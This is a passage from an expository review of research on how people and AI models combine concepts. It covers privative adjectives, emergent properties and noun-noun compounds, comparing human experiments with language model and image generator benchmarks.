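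The traditional division is too simple. Ross, Davidson and Kim (2025), in *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?*, summarise a study that asked people whether the thing described by an adjective-noun pair is still an example of the noun. The study used 798 pairs, drawn from 102 nouns and 12 adjectives, half of them adjectives traditionally classed as privative, and people answered on a five-point scale from "definitely not" to "definitely yes". The same adjective removed membership for some nouns and not others. People generally count a counterfeit watch as a watch, presumably because it tells the time whoever made it, whereas a dollar bill is a dollar because of who issued it. Even "homemade", which should leave membership intact, may remove it when applied to "cat".

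People also disagree about many of these cases, partly because they imagine different things. A "fake crowd" could mean paid actors, who are arguably still a crowd, or painted dummies, which aren't. The title of the human study describes fake reefs as "sometimes reefs and sometimes not".

But people often agree, including about phrases they have probably never heard. Of the 798 pairs, 180 never occur in C4, a very large collection of web text, and their ratings varied about as much as those of common pairs. People must have some way of working out the answer.

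*Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?* put the same questions to language models and compared the probabilities they gave to the five answers with the spread of human answers. The measure of mismatch, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The best model overall, Llama 3 70B, averaged 0.08 for the subsective adjectives, which is very close. For the privative ones it averaged 0.26. Giving all five answers equal probability would have scored 0.20, so on the adjectives that matter most here the best model did worse than no information at all. (Two others, Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 8B, managed 0.18.)

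The main problem was overconfidence. Llama 3 70B answered "definitely yes" too often for the privative adjectives, and it didn't use "unsure" the way people do. When asked whether a homemade cat is a cat, people spread their answers evenly from "definitely not" to "probably yes", while nearly all the models were mostly certain that it is. Most models answered "definitely yes" to the question in the paper's title, while most people answered "probably yes".

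This comparison may be unfair to the models. Human answers vary partly because different people imagine different things, whereas a model's probabilities describe the uncertainty of a single respondent. The researchers therefore had Llama 3 70B write twelve short stories about each phrase and judge the phrase in each story. This helped a good deal for the homemade cat, because the stories included knitted and cardboard cats. But overall, the share of pairs with a reasonably human-like spread fell from 75% to 61%. So imagining too few cases doesn't fully explain the models' trouble, though more varied stories might have worked better.

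Novelty did not cause the errors. Llama 3 70B matched people about as well on phrases absent from C4 as on common ones. C4 is only a stand-in for the models' undisclosed training data, which may have included some of those phrases, but there is no sign that the models relied on having seen them.

### Is analogy enough?

A model could handle new phrases by analogy, without combining any meanings. A counterfeit watch is a watch, and a scarf is an accessory like a watch, so a counterfeit scarf is probably a scarf. Ross and colleagues tested whether such analogies could explain the results.

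They wrote a program that stored the human ratings for the 279 most common pairs and predicted the rest from up to five of the most similar stored pairs. On phrases that never occur in C4, the program's average divergence from the human ratings was 0.25 at best, compared with 0.17 for Llama 3 70B. The program's errors explained only 12% of the variation in Llama's errors, which suggests that Llama was using a different method.

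They also asked 143 people to find an analogy for each phrase in a set and, if they found one, to use it to answer. People found an analogy 56% of the time. Most of the resulting judgements resembled those of people who had reasoned freely, but some were badly wrong. For instance, most homemade things are good examples of their kind, so analogy pushes people towards accepting homemade money as money, although the original participants had rejected it.

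Ross and colleagues conclude from this that analogy explains many of these judgements but not all, and that people and the better language models probably also combine the meanings of the words. The evidence for people is fairly good, although each phrase had at most twelve ratings and no single phrase showed a statistically significant shift. The evidence for models is weaker because the analogy program had a tiny memory. A language model has read a vast number of phrases, and an analogy program with that many to draw on might match people much better. People also drew analogies much more freely than the program did, and someone who gets from "false impression" to "wrong interpretation" has probably already understood "false impression".

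### What should a human-like language model do?

If a language model combines concepts as people do, its confidence in an inherited property should fall by degrees. It shouldn't copy the noun's properties at full strength or lose them altogether. More specifically:

- An atypical modifier should lower its confidence more than a typical one.
- The properties it finds most believable of the plain noun should remain the most believable of the modified one.
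- Without context, it should even become slightly less sure that jungle ravens are birds, and a short passage about them should restore its confidence.

Doubting that jungle ravens are birds is a human quirk, and arguably a mistake. A model that never doubted it would be less human-like but more logical.

No published study seems to have tested the modifier effect directly in language models. Existing studies address related questions, and the earliest examine whether models attribute a kind's properties to a new subtype at all.

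*COMPS* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022) tested 22 language models with invented words. A model that has learned that robins can fly and penguins can't should assign a higher probability to "can fly" after "A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug" than after the same words with "penguin" in place of "robin". On average the models got this right 68.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Adding an irrelevant sentence about a second invented animal, such as "A dax is a penguin", reduced accuracy to 59.2% when it came before the sentence about the wug, and to 47.2%, no better than chance, when it came between that sentence and the conclusion.

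Confidence did fall here, but not in the human way, because it depended on where an irrelevant sentence appeared. The models seem to have linked "fly" to whichever animal was mentioned last. The larger models that read from left to right were affected most, and one with six billion parameters scored up to 26 points below chance. The models also chose correctly for the wug in 41% of cases where they got the facts about the real animals wrong, so some of their successes were probably luck or word association. Misra and colleagues didn't give the task to people, who might also find the extra sentence distracting. These models are now very old, so their results are weak evidence about current ones.

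Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, study something closer to the modifier effect. They tested how 28 models reason with generics, which are general statements that allow exceptions, such as "Birds fly". One of their 20 inference patterns goes from "Birds fly" to "White birds fly". Another adds an irrelevant fact, much as *COMPS* did, but this rarely affected the best models' answers. On the 15 least controversial patterns, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered about 96% of the questions correctly.

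However, the models could answer only yes or no, and the correct answer for the white birds was yes. A person who thinks white birds are slightly less likely to fly would also say yes, so these scores can't reveal a graded effect. The models also started from a stated premise, whereas the human participants relied on what they already believed about ducks.

Another of Kirkpatrick and Sterken's findings gives some reason to expect models to copy properties too readily. Given that dogs have a tail and that David is a dog, it is reasonable to infer that David has a tail, but this doesn't follow deductively, since some dogs have none. On such questions, the models accepted the reasonable inference about 80% of the time on average, but correctly denied that it was deductive only about 25% of the time. Either they interpret "dogs" as "all dogs", or they tend to answer yes. A model that interprets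 "ravens are black" as "all ravens are black" should rate "jungle ravens are black" just as highly, whereas people lower their ratings even when the sentence does say "all". But the models tested here also date from 2024 or earlier.

### Which beliefs would have to change?

Recent work on generics offers a way to look for the source of any drop. People accept "Lions have manes" but not "Lions are male", although more lions are male than have manes. Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, start from a formula that Ryu and colleagues had fitted to human ratings of statements like these:

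*A* = −1.81 + 0.04*P* + 1.16*C* − 0.01*PC*

*A* is how acceptable the statement is, from −3 to +3. *P* is prevalence, the chance that a member of the kind has the property, from 0 to 100. *C* is cue validity, how likely something with the property is to belong to the kind, from −3 to +3. Lionesses have no manes, which lowers *P* for "lions have manes", but an animal with a mane is quite likely to be a lion, and this high *C* makes up for the lower *P*.

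The formula suggests that the modifier effect may also come from a drop in cue validity. A bird with webbed feet may well be a duck, but it is very unlikely to be a baby Peruvian duck, so the modifier reduces cue validity even if every duck in Peru has webbed feet. According to the formula, losing one point of cue validity lowers acceptability by 1.16 − 0.01*P*, which is 0.66 points when half the kind has the property and only roughly 0.16 when all of it does (the published coefficients are rounded). "Quacking" hardly changes cue validity, so the formula also predicts a smaller effect for typical modifiers, which neither prototype model could explain.

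This can't be the whole explanation in people, because it doesn't cover "Jungle ravens are birds". Ryu and colleagues found that the acceptability of statements about category membership depends mainly on prevalence, and every jungle raven is a bird. Participants in the human experiments were also rating how likely a sentence was to be true, not whether they would accept it. But if a model follows the formula, a modifier should reduce its endorsement of rarer properties more than of nearly universal ones.

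Abassy and colleagues found that the twelve models they tested roughly follow the formula. Higher prevalence and higher cue validity both made models more willing to accept a statement. Cue validity mattered most when prevalence was low, though this interaction was rarely significant for individual models. A model's judgment of whether the statement was factually accurate mattered more than either, but models still rejected up to a quarter of the statements they considered accurate.

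In six smaller models, the team also found directions in the internal vectors that correspond to prevalence, cue validity and accuracy. Pushing a vector along one of these directions changed the model's acceptance of the statement as expected, and much more than pushing it in a random direction. The same method could show how the vector changes when "ducks" becomes "baby ducks". Movement mainly along the cue validity direction would indicate that the model represents the group as smaller, while movement along the accuracy direction would indicate lower confidence in the fact.

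### A direct test

A direct test would be easy to run because the sentences already exist. A researcher could ask a model to rate each version from 1 to 10, in separate conversations so that it can't compare them. Averaging the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, would be better than using the single number it writes, because a typical modifier lowers people's ratings by less than a point. A useful second condition would ask about both versions side by side. People mostly answer "equally likely" in that case, and a human-like model should too.

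A researcher could also skip the questions and measure the probability a model assigns to "have webbed feet" after "Ducks" and after "Baby ducks". Abassy and colleagues found that such probabilities agree less well with human ratings than a model's answers do, probably because they also reflect how common and how long the words are. That matters less here, because the words for the property are the same in both versions. But a strange phrase like "baby Peruvian ducks" could still make almost any continuation less predictable. As a control, the researcher could add a property that the noun lacks, such as "have antlers". If its probability also falls, the odd phrase is probably the cause.

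A model that starts from the noun should show a considerably higher correlation between the two versions than the human figure of about 0.4, which would be the wrong target because noise in the ratings lowered it and a model's weighted ratings contain much less noise. The size of the drop is also a poor guide on its own, since a model could match the human average by subtracting a point and a half from every modified sentence, whatever the modifier. Comparing "quacking" with "baby" would reveal this. So would adding the passage about Tibetan pigeons, which should restore the model's confidence that they are birds but not that they live in parks.

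## Where do properties that neither part has come from?

Combinations gain properties as well as losing them. People believe that pet birds talk, although they don't believe this of pets or of birds in general. Selective modification can't explain this because it only adjusts dimensions the noun already has, and a composite prototype can't explain it if it only pools what the two concepts contain.

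Hampton (1996), in *Emergent Attributes in Combined Concepts*, suggests that emergent properties have two sources, one of which is memory. "Pet bird" makes people think of parrots and mynah birds, and they report what they know about those birds, such as that they talk. People could not work out this property from the concepts "pet" and "bird" alone.

The other source is reasoning through a scenario. Few people have met a pet skunk, but anyone who imagines one living in a house will realize that the smell would be a problem, and may conclude that a pet skunk must have lost its ability to stink, probably through surgery. Similarly, a pet snake presumably has no venom gland. The same property can come from either source, as with the caged pet birds, so you can't tell from a list of the properties people give how they arrived at them.

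### How common are they?

Emergent properties are rare for everyday categories. In Hampton's 1987 study, participants listed properties of two categories, such as birds and pets, and of their combination. New groups then rated how important each property was to one of the categories or to the combination. Hampton counted a property as emergent if it scored above the scale's midpoint for the combination and below it for both categories. Of 174 properties, only 3 met this standard for both word orders ("birds which are pets" and "pets which are birds"), and 11 met it for at least one. The three were being small and living in a cage, for pet birds, and having spectators, for sports which are games.

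These figures understate how common emergence was. Most of the 174 properties could not have counted as emergent, because people already considered them important to one of the parts. Only 37 were unimportant to both parts. Of those, 8% emerged on the strict scoring and 30% on the lenient one.

Most of the eleven new properties seem to come from memories of familiar things. For example, tools that are also weapons have a blade, presumably because people think of knives. New properties were also more common where the categories overlap less. Few pets are birds and few birds are pets, so pet birds can easily differ from most members of either category. Oddly, talking is not among the eleven.

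Hampton later tried to rule out memory by using negated categories, such as "vehicles which are not machines". If no vehicle has a property, then no particular kind of vehicle can have it either, so familiar examples shouldn't matter. Participants estimated what proportion of each category had each property. Of 51 properties that they gave to 0% of the main category, six rose to 10% or more for the narrower one. For instance, they judged that no vehicles are natural, but that 35% of vehicles which are not machines are natural. They had probably stretched "vehicle" to include animals that people ride. Stretching a concept can therefore also produce a new property, although here too people seem to have relied on familiar examples.

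Combinations of social categories produce many more such properties. In *Creating complex social conjunction categories from simple categories*, Hastie, Schroeder and Weber (1990) first asked students to list properties of typical members of categories such as "mechanics" and "female mechanics". Many of the properties listed for the combinations had not come up for either part. In a second experiment, students rated categories on 15 scales, such as warm to cold. A rating counted as emergent if a student placed the combination at least one step outside the range between their own ratings of the two parts. According to Hampton's account, 23% of ratings were emergent for pairs that fit together, such as "feminist social worker", and 33% for pairs that clash, such as "feminist bank teller".

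These percentages aren't comparable with 3 out of 174, because they count individual ratings, and a student who answers a little carelessly will sometimes land outside the range by accident. Someone who rated all three categories at random on a fine scale would do so two times in three. The difference between 23% and 33% is more convincing, because carelessness alone should have produced fewer emergent ratings for clashing categories. Their ratings should be further apart, which leaves less room outside the range.

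Clashing categories probably produce new properties because people try to explain the clash. Hampton describes a study by Ziva Kunda and colleagues in which people explained how a Harvard graduate came to be a carpenter. Some supposed that the carpenter had dropped out or become disillusioned with business, and others that he or she wanted to make very fine furniture. When Hastie's students explained their ratings, some had remembered a person they knew, while others had applied a general rule about life or imagined how the person would cope. Hutter and Crisp, in *The composition of category conjunctions*, found that people rely relatively more on emergent properties when a social combination is unfamiliar. This would fit if people work out a scenario when they have no examples to remember.

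But a clash between the parts doesn't always produce new properties. In another experiment Hampton reviews, people considered pairs of conflicting personality traits, such as "thorough and haphazard". Of 25 behaviours likely for at least one trait, 9 became unlikely for the combination, but no new behaviours emerged. Hampton suggests that people rarely invent behaviour to explain odd traits, although they readily invent traits to explain odd behaviour.

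The scenario also depends on who imagines it. Hampton and two colleagues asked people to judge combinations such as "socialist stockbroker" from the point of view of one group or the other. Of 63 properties that were false of both parts, 22 (35%) were true of the combination. From an Oxford graduate's point of view, a graduate who works in a factory was lazy or had possibly had a breakdown, while from a factory worker's, the same person was an under-achiever. People often called the socialist stockbroker a hypocrite, but this property wasn't emergent, because socialists and stockbrokers already thought each other hypocrites.

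That 35% is close to the 30% for everyday categories under lenient scoring, where each property had two chances to qualify. So the difference between everyday and social categories may be smaller than it first appears.

Memory helps least with things that don't exist. Hampton asked 19 people to describe impossible objects, such as a piece of furniture that is also a fruit. By his rough count, about 170 of the 390 properties they gave were emergent. He had asked them how each object would differ from ordinary examples, which invited such answers, but they were clearly solving problems. Fruit rots and furniture should last, so some imagined a fruit that decays very slowly, while others imagined a chair that needs regular replacement. One person said a lampshade that is also a book would catch fire, and another said it was fire-resistant.

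### Which comes first, "white" or "round"?

People confirm that peeled apples are white more easily than they confirm that they are round, and *Feature Availability in Conceptual Combination* reports that this holds even when the words appear extremely briefly. If people retrieved the properties of the parts before combining them, they should know "round" first, because it comes straight from "apple", while "white" requires working out what peeling does. Springer and Murphy concluded that people don't analyse the parts first and interpret the whole afterwards.

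Estes and Glucksberg (1999), in *Relevance and Feature Accessibility in Combined Concepts*, offer a simpler explanation. People assume that a speaker who mentions peeling has a reason to, so they expect to hear something that distinguishes peeled apples from other apples, such as "white" rather than "round".

They tested this with short stories. In one, a couple with no lawn bowls used peeled apples instead, which made roundness relevant. In another, a chef used peeled apples in a colourful centrepiece. The 36 students took an average of 1,980 milliseconds to confirm the noun's property and 2,117 to confirm the phrase's after stories that made the noun's property relevant. After the other stories the order reversed, with 2,222 milliseconds for the noun's property and 1,921 for the phrase's. Adding the word "even" had a similar effect. Without a story, a second group confirmed sentences like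 "Peeled apples are white" about 300 milliseconds faster than sentences like "Peeled apples are round". When the sentences began with "even", as in "Even peeled apples are round", the noun's property was confirmed 72 milliseconds faster than the phrase's. Estes (2000), in *Feature accessibility in conceptual combination*, also reports that brief contexts can reverse the order.

Two seconds is also long enough for people to retrieve a property, combine the concepts and notice that a sentence is odd. When people must answer at a fixed moment instead, they are more accurate about the noun's properties during the first second, and equally accurate about both kinds by three seconds. *Conceptual Combination During Sentence Comprehension* also found that the noun's properties come to mind first as people listen to a sentence. It tested this by measuring their responses to words presented separately.

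So Springer and Murphy's result is compatible with a model in which the mind retrieves the parts' properties first. Their participants may have been slow to confirm "Peeled apples are round" for much the same reason that students in the modifier-effect experiments disliked sentences with a pointless modifier.

The same ambiguity would affect a language model, because people mostly write what they consider relevant. A high probability for "white" after "Peeled apples are" could reflect relevance rather than what the model computes first. A human-like model should give "round" a higher probability after "Even peeled apples are", which would be easy to check.

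### What should language models find hard?

Language models should do well when their training text describes the combination, and worse when they have to work out a scenario. Plenty of text mentions that pet birds talk, but much less describes what would have to change for a lampshade to also be a book.

The most detailed evidence on emergent properties comes from CCPT (Conceptual Combination with Property Type), the dataset by Song and colleagues that includes the peeled apple. It contains 12,315 phrases paired with a property and a label for its type, and it supports three tasks:

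- Given a phrase, produce an emergent or cancelled property, such as "unstable" for "an apple on a toothpick".
- Given a noun and an emergent property, produce a phrase. For "apple" and "rare", "a blue apple" is a good answer, because neither apples nor blue things are rare.
- Given a phrase and a property, identify the property's type.

To score the first two tasks, a judge rates how strongly the phrase, the head noun and the modifier each have the property, on a scale from 0 to 1. If these ratings are *R*ₙ, *R*ₕ and *R*ₘ, the scores are

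emergence = max(*R*ₙ − max(*R*ₕ, *R*ₘ), 0)

cancellation = max(max(*R*ₕ, *R*ₘ) − *R*ₙ, 0)

Suppose the judge gives "white" 0.9 for peeled apples, 0.2 for apples and 0.1 for peeled things. Its emergence score is 0.7.

The table shows average scores, multiplied by 100, for models that answered without special prompting. The reference answers are the dataset's own.

| Respondent | Emergent property | Cancelled property | Phrase for an emergent property |
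|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.6 | 50.3 | 21.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 40.2 | 52.7 | 24.5 |
| GPT-4o | 40.8 | 55.5 | 20.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.6 | 59.8 | 24.2 |
| o1-mini | 42.1 | 61.3 | 24.5 |
| o1 | 43.5 | 68.4 | 32.6 |
| People | 49.2 | 58.6 | 38.0 |
| Reference answers | 58.4 | 69.5 | 59.9 |

Song and colleagues conclude that models are worse at identifying the properties a combination gains (emergent) than those it loses (cancelled). The raw scores don't quite establish this, because the reference answers also score lower on emergence. Relative to the reference answers, people scored 84% on both, while OpenAI's o1, which reasons before it answers, scored 98% on cancelled properties but only 74% on emergent ones. From Llama to o1, the cancellation score rose by 18 points and the emergence score by only 2.

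The models did worst when they had to invent a phrase, mostly because they chose modifiers that already had the target property. For example, "burned banknote" is a poor answer for "useless" because burned things tend to be useless. o1's phrases had the target property slightly more strongly than people's phrases did (74.0 against 72.5). But the part of each phrase that had the property more strongly already scored 43.8 in o1's phrases, compared with 36.4 in people's.

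The third task suggests why. GPT-4o identified 90% of emergent properties correctly, but it also labelled 60% of inherited properties as emergent. The test had equal numbers of four types, yet GPT-4o labelled nearly half the items "emergent", and most of those labels were wrong. It was 96% accurate at telling when a phrase had a property, but 56% accurate overall at identifying the property's type. A separate group of people scored 81% on the types.

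So GPT-4o often identified a combination's properties correctly but not where they came from. Outside psychology experiments, people rarely need to identify the source either. Someone can know that a pet skunk has lost its smell without classifying that property as emergent. A low emergence score is therefore weak evidence that a model can't work out new properties.

The dataset doesn't separate memory from reasoning, either. Many of its phrases come from comparisons in public sources such as books and Wikipedia, like an economy "as unstable as an apple on a toothpick". A model may have seen the sentence that supplied the answer, even though the phrases are unusual, which should make answering from memory hard.

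The human scores come from only five students, and one to three of them completed each test. GPT-4o judged all the answers in the table, including its own. Its ratings agreed well with people's on a sample of 300 pairs (a correlation of 0.85). Human judges who scored 30 answers to the phrase task also gave people much higher scores than GPT-4o (39.0 to 20.4). A more basic problem is that the people who labelled the dataset often disagreed about which properties were emergent. Their agreement was 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

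### Does it help to imitate human association?

Song and colleagues also tried a prompting method based on spreading activation, a theory from the 1970s about how people search memory. In this theory, thinking of one concept partly activates the concepts linked to it, which activate others in turn. "Peeled" might activate "knife" and "skin", and "skin" might then activate "flesh", which is white.

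The method starts with the two concepts and collects related ones, either from the model itself or from ConceptNet. The model then discards those that are barely related to the original pair. Both steps repeat up to five times, stopping early if the list barely changes, and the model uses the final list to answer.

With ConceptNet, the method raised GPT-4o's score from 40.8 to 45.8 for emergent properties, from 55.5 to 63.3 for cancelled ones, and from 20.4 to 26.9 for phrases. Asking GPT-4o to think step by step helped less. But the method lowered Qwen's score for phrases slightly, while thinking step by step raised it slightly.

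The gains only weakly support spreading activation as an account of how combination works. For emergent properties, GPT-4o had already reached 45.1 after the first round, so most of the benefit came from listing related ideas once. For cancelled properties, discarding irrelevant ideas mattered more. Without that step, the score was 55.6, about the same as with no list.

GPT-4o could evidently also produce better answers than it usually gave, though the measured gain is inflated because the same judge both chose and scored the attempts. When the researchers kept the best of five attempts, the model's emergence score for properties rose to 57.8, close to the reference answers' score.

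### Have newer models caught up?

All six of those models date from 2024. In *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans*, Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues (2025) tested 75 people and 35 language models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on related tasks. One task, blending, asks for a new concept that merges two unrelated things and has some properties of its own. Given the economist Adam Smith and bacteria, Claude Opus 4.5 proposed a "market colony". The colony has division of labour, taken from Smith, and the emergent property that useful practices spread through it by contagion.

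People scored below nearly every model on the blending task, the reverse of the CCPT result. This doesn't show that newer models are now better than people at working out emergent properties, because the task also requires finding an abstract idea that links the two inputs, which models struggled with most. People may also have found the exercise strange. CCPT scores for these newer models would be more informative, but none seem to exist.

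Blending was still the hardest task for both groups. The models scored 10 to 16 percentage points lower on it than on finding chains of association or analogies. They also tended to invent the same things. Across the tasks that involved invention, about one in five concepts had at least two properties that another model also invented for the same item, and this overlap was 14 times more likely for blends than for analogies. Hampton's participants, by contrast, sometimes gave opposite answers about the same imaginary object. Average scores would not show this difference, so a researcher who wants to know whether models imagine scenarios as people do should also compare how much each group's answers vary.

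### Can image generators draw emergent properties?

Image generators often fail to draw a property that the prompt only implies. In *Science-T2I*, Li, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested 18 generators on prompts whose correct picture depends on scientific knowledge. "An unripe apple", for example, should produce a green apple. The best generator, FLUX.2 [dev], scored 47.8 out of 100 for showing the implied result, and most scored between 20 and 35. The researchers scored the images with a vision-language model and gave no credit for the implied property if the image lacked anything the prompt mentioned.

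Green may not be a purely emergent property of unripe apples, since people also associate it with unripe fruit in general. The typical wrong answer is a red apple, which the researchers describe as the superficial interpretation because it follows the usual picture of an apple and ignores what "unripe" implies. A generator that draws a red apple keeps the red it should have cancelled and misses the green.

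When the researchers replaced each prompt with one that described the result directly, such as "a green apple", scores rose by about 35 points on average. Z-Image, a recent generator known for photorealism, rose from 26.7 to 73.4. So these generators could often draw the right picture but didn't infer what it should be. GPT-Image-2.5 similarly improved when a language model spelled out the inference in its prompt.

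Part of the problem may be the text encoder, which turns the prompt into vectors. Li, Chai and colleagues found that CLIP tends to place an implicit prompt closer to its superficial version than to its correct one. For example, it would place an unripe apple closer to a red apple than to a green one. But a better encoder may not be enough. *T2I-ReasonBench* (2025) tested 16 generators on tasks including idioms and scientific reasoning, and found that the image often doesn't show the correct inference even when the part that processes text can make it. *Dual-Process Image Generation* (2025) gives the example of a pen in a cup of water, which should look bent because water refracts light. It reports that generators can get such pictures wrong even when the prompt includes the correct inference.

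One result from Li, Chai and colleagues complicates the prediction that memory should be easier for models than reasoning. They trained a version of CLIP to evaluate whether an image is scientifically accurate. Nearly all its remaining errors involved facts about particular things, such as the colour a particular metal burns. It did better when one condition affected all objects in the same way, as when objects float without gravity. This model evaluates images rather than generating them, and it was trained on the kinds of task it was tested on. Still, once a model has learned a general rule, applying it to a new object may be easier than recalling a separate fact about each object.

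Nobody appears to have tested image generators on the phrases psychologists use, or compared familiar and unfamiliar combinations that require the same inference. "A snowman in spring" and "a snowman in a sauna" would make a good pair because both snowmen should be melting, but photographs of the second are presumably much rarer. A third prompt, "a half-melted snowman in a sauna", would show whether the generator can draw the scene. If the generator draws the spring snowman melting, but the sauna snowman melting only when the prompt specifies it, it is probably relying on pictures from its training data.

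## How do people interpret a new pair of nouns?

The adjective in "blue apple" specifies which dimension of the apple to change, but a noun in the same position doesn't. A "snake mouse" could be a mouse that snakes eat, a mouse with venom, or a long, thin mouse, and the grammar is the same for all three. In *On the Combinatorial Semantics of Noun Pairs*, Wisniewski and Gentner (1991) call this relational ambiguity, because people know what each noun means but not how the two fit together. They describe an experiment in which people understood adjective phrases like "pleasant punishment" faster than noun pairs like "bear punishment", even though the modifying nouns were more common words than the adjectives.

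Most interpretations are of two kinds. In a relational interpretation, both concepts stay whole and the reader supplies a link between them, as when "snake mouse" is read as "a mouse that snakes eat". In a property interpretation, the reader applies a property of the modifier to the head noun, as in "a long, thin mouse". Costello and Keane (1997), in *Polysemy in Conceptual Combination*, report that each kind made up 30 to 50% of the answers in earlier studies. Hybrids, such as an animal that is part snake and part mouse, made up at most 10%. Psychologists disagree about whether the two main kinds come from two mental processes or one.

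### Filling a role or moving a property

The psychologist Edward Wisniewski proposed that people interpret a new pair of nouns using two processes. In one, they imagine a scenario and assign the nouns to its roles. Eating, for example, has a role for the eater and a role for the thing eaten, and snakes and mice fit these roles well.

The other process compares the two concepts:

1. It lines up the dimensions that snakes and mice share, such as body shape, skin and number of legs.
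2. It looks for a dimension on which they differ. Snakes are long and thin, while mice are short and round.
3. It gives the mouse the snake's value on that dimension.

As Connell and Lynott (2011) describe this dual-process account, the processes run in parallel and the one that wins supplies the interpretation.

People should be more likely to compare two nouns when they are similar, because similar things share more dimensions on which they can differ. Snakes and mice both have skin, heads and ways of moving. A snake and a box have little to compare, but a box can obviously contain a snake. Wisniewski and Bradley Love found that when two nouns are very similar, people do reach property interpretations faster than relational ones.

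Established phrases show a related pattern. Pairs of animal and plant names often describe a property, as in "zebra finch" and "spider plant", while pairs of artefact names more often describe a relation, as in "card file". But similarity may not be the reason, since artefacts also have functions that suggest a relation. Wisniewski and Gentner report that people understood phrases like "jacket box" faster than ones like "jacket fork", presumably because a box can hold almost anything and a fork has few uses.

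A property also changes when people transfer it from one noun to the other. A snake mouse, for example, is long for a mouse but not two metres long, and it probably still has legs. From four experiments, Wisniewski (1998) concluded in *Property instantiation in conceptual combination* that people use the modifier's property to construct a new version that suits the combination. The new version should resemble the original more closely when the nouns are more alike, so a snake lizard could be much more snake-shaped than a snake mouse. Sometimes it is unclear where the property belongs. In *Imagery and the Interpretation of Ambiguous Noun-Noun Combinations*, Hampton, Francis and Robson give the example of a "robin snake" with a red patch on its breast, which requires the reader to decide where a snake's breast is.

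The main objection to the comparison process is that people also transfer properties between very different things. *A Reanalysis of the CARIN Theory of Conceptual Combination* (Maguire, Devereux and colleagues, 2007) cites Estes and Glucksberg's example of "feather luggage", which people can interpret as light luggage. Feathers and suitcases have little in common, but lightness is a striking property of feathers and weight matters in luggage. People are unlikely to interpret "feather storage" as light storage, because weight doesn't matter in storage. So people may need only a striking property of the first thing and a dimension of the second, such as weight, to which it applies. Overall similarity would then help because similar things are more likely to share the right dimension.

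### Competition among relations

*Influence of Thematic Relations on the Comprehension of Modifier-Noun Combinations* (Gagné and Shoben, 1997) proposed that people understand a phrase like "mountain stream" by finding the relation that links its parts, here location (a stream in the mountains). Its theory, CARIN ("competition among relations in nominals"), has 16 general relations, including FOR, HAS, MADE OF, LOCATED and ABOUT. According to the theory, people know from experience how often each relation goes with a given modifier, and the relations compete. The more common a relation is for that modifier, the faster people find it. If no relation works, people can fall back on similarity ("a mouse like a snake") and look for a property to transfer. The theory therefore predicts that property interpretations are slow and fairly rare.

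Let *P* be the proportion of a modifier's past combinations that used the relation in question, and let *P*₁, *P*₂ and *P*₃ be the proportions for its three most common rivals. The strength of the relation is

*P* / (*P* + *P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₃)

Suppose that 40% of phrases beginning with "snake" use the relation FOR, 20% use HAS (as in "snake skin"), 10% use ABOUT and 10% use LOCATED, with the rest spread thinly over other relations. For "snake mouse", the strength of FOR (a mouse meant as food for snakes) is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.5, and the strength of LOCATED (a mouse inside a snake) is 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125. The calculation uses only the frequencies for "snake" and ignores the word "mouse". People should therefore understand the phrase faster when it means a mouse meant as food for snakes than when it means a mouse inside a snake.

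Gagné and Shoben paired 91 modifiers with 91 head nouns to estimate how often each noun occurs with each relation. They judged 3,239 of the 8,281 pairs sensible and sorted these by relation. For the modifier "mountain", the relation was LOCATED in 82% of its sensible pairs and MADE OF in 1%, so "mountain goat" (LOCATED) should be easier to understand than "mountain range" (MADE OF).

Gagné and Shoben then timed people as they judged whether phrases made sense. The relation between the nouns was common for both nouns in 19 phrases, only for the modifier in another 19, such as "mountain cloud", and only for the head noun in the last 19. People were slowest when the relation was uncommon for the modifier. Whether it was common for the head noun made no reliable difference. Gagné and Shoben later cited further experiments in which past use of the modifier mattered but past use of the head noun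 did not.

### Problems with the competition theory

Pairing every modifier with the same 91 nouns produces many phrases that nobody uses. Maguire and colleagues therefore classified 3,501 noun pairs from the British National Corpus, a collection of more than 100 million words of written and spoken English. LOCATED accounted for only 51% of the phrases with "mountain", because people also mention mountain peaks and mountain chains. The change was larger for "servant", where the relation IS, as in "servant girl", rose from 5% to 76% because few of the original 91 head nouns could be servants. According to the corpus figures, about half the phrases in the experiment were in the wrong group.

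If people learn these proportions from experience, the corpus figures should predict response times better than the original ones. They did no better, with correlations of −0.33 and −0.34, though an experiment with only 57 phrases could easily miss a modest improvement. Maguire and colleagues suggest that relation frequency may be a by-product of what the concepts contain. Mountains are places, which would explain both why people often use "mountain" to give a location and why they easily understand it that way.

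The evidence for competition itself is weaker. The formula above can't distinguish one strong rival from several weak ones. A relation with a proportion of 0.5 scores 0.5 whether a single rival has the other half or three rivals share it. The version Gagné and Shoben fitted to their data instead replaces each *P* with *e*^(−36*P*). They chose 36 to fit the response times. In this version, a low result means an easy phrase.

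This version gives the most influence to the rarest relation. In the snake example, doubling the strongest rival from 0.2 to 0.4 creates a tie for first place, which ought to make the phrase much harder, but the result rises by only about 1%. Reducing the weakest rival from 0.1 to 0.05 should hardly matter, but it lowers the result by about 70%. Gagné and Shoben's version correlated better with response times (0.44) than the plain proportions, but without the fitted number its correlation fell to 0.34, the same strength as that of the plain proportions.

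Maguire and colleagues also tested directly for competition between relations. Among phrases that used the modifier's most common relation, people took an average of 1,030 milliseconds when another relation was within 10 percentage points of it, and 1,073 milliseconds when none was within 60 points. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and it was in the opposite direction from what the theory predicts.

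The head noun must also affect the interpretation. Wisniewski and Gentner point out that a flower man sells flowers, a flower garden contains them, a flower painting depicts one and a flower necklace consists of them. *The Influence of Interactional Semantic Patterns on the Interpretation of Noun–Noun Compounds* (Maguire, Maguire and Cater, 2010) cites research suggesting that regularities in interpretation depend on the pair of categories more than on the individual modifier. For example, a noun for a material followed by a noun for an object usually means an object made of that material.

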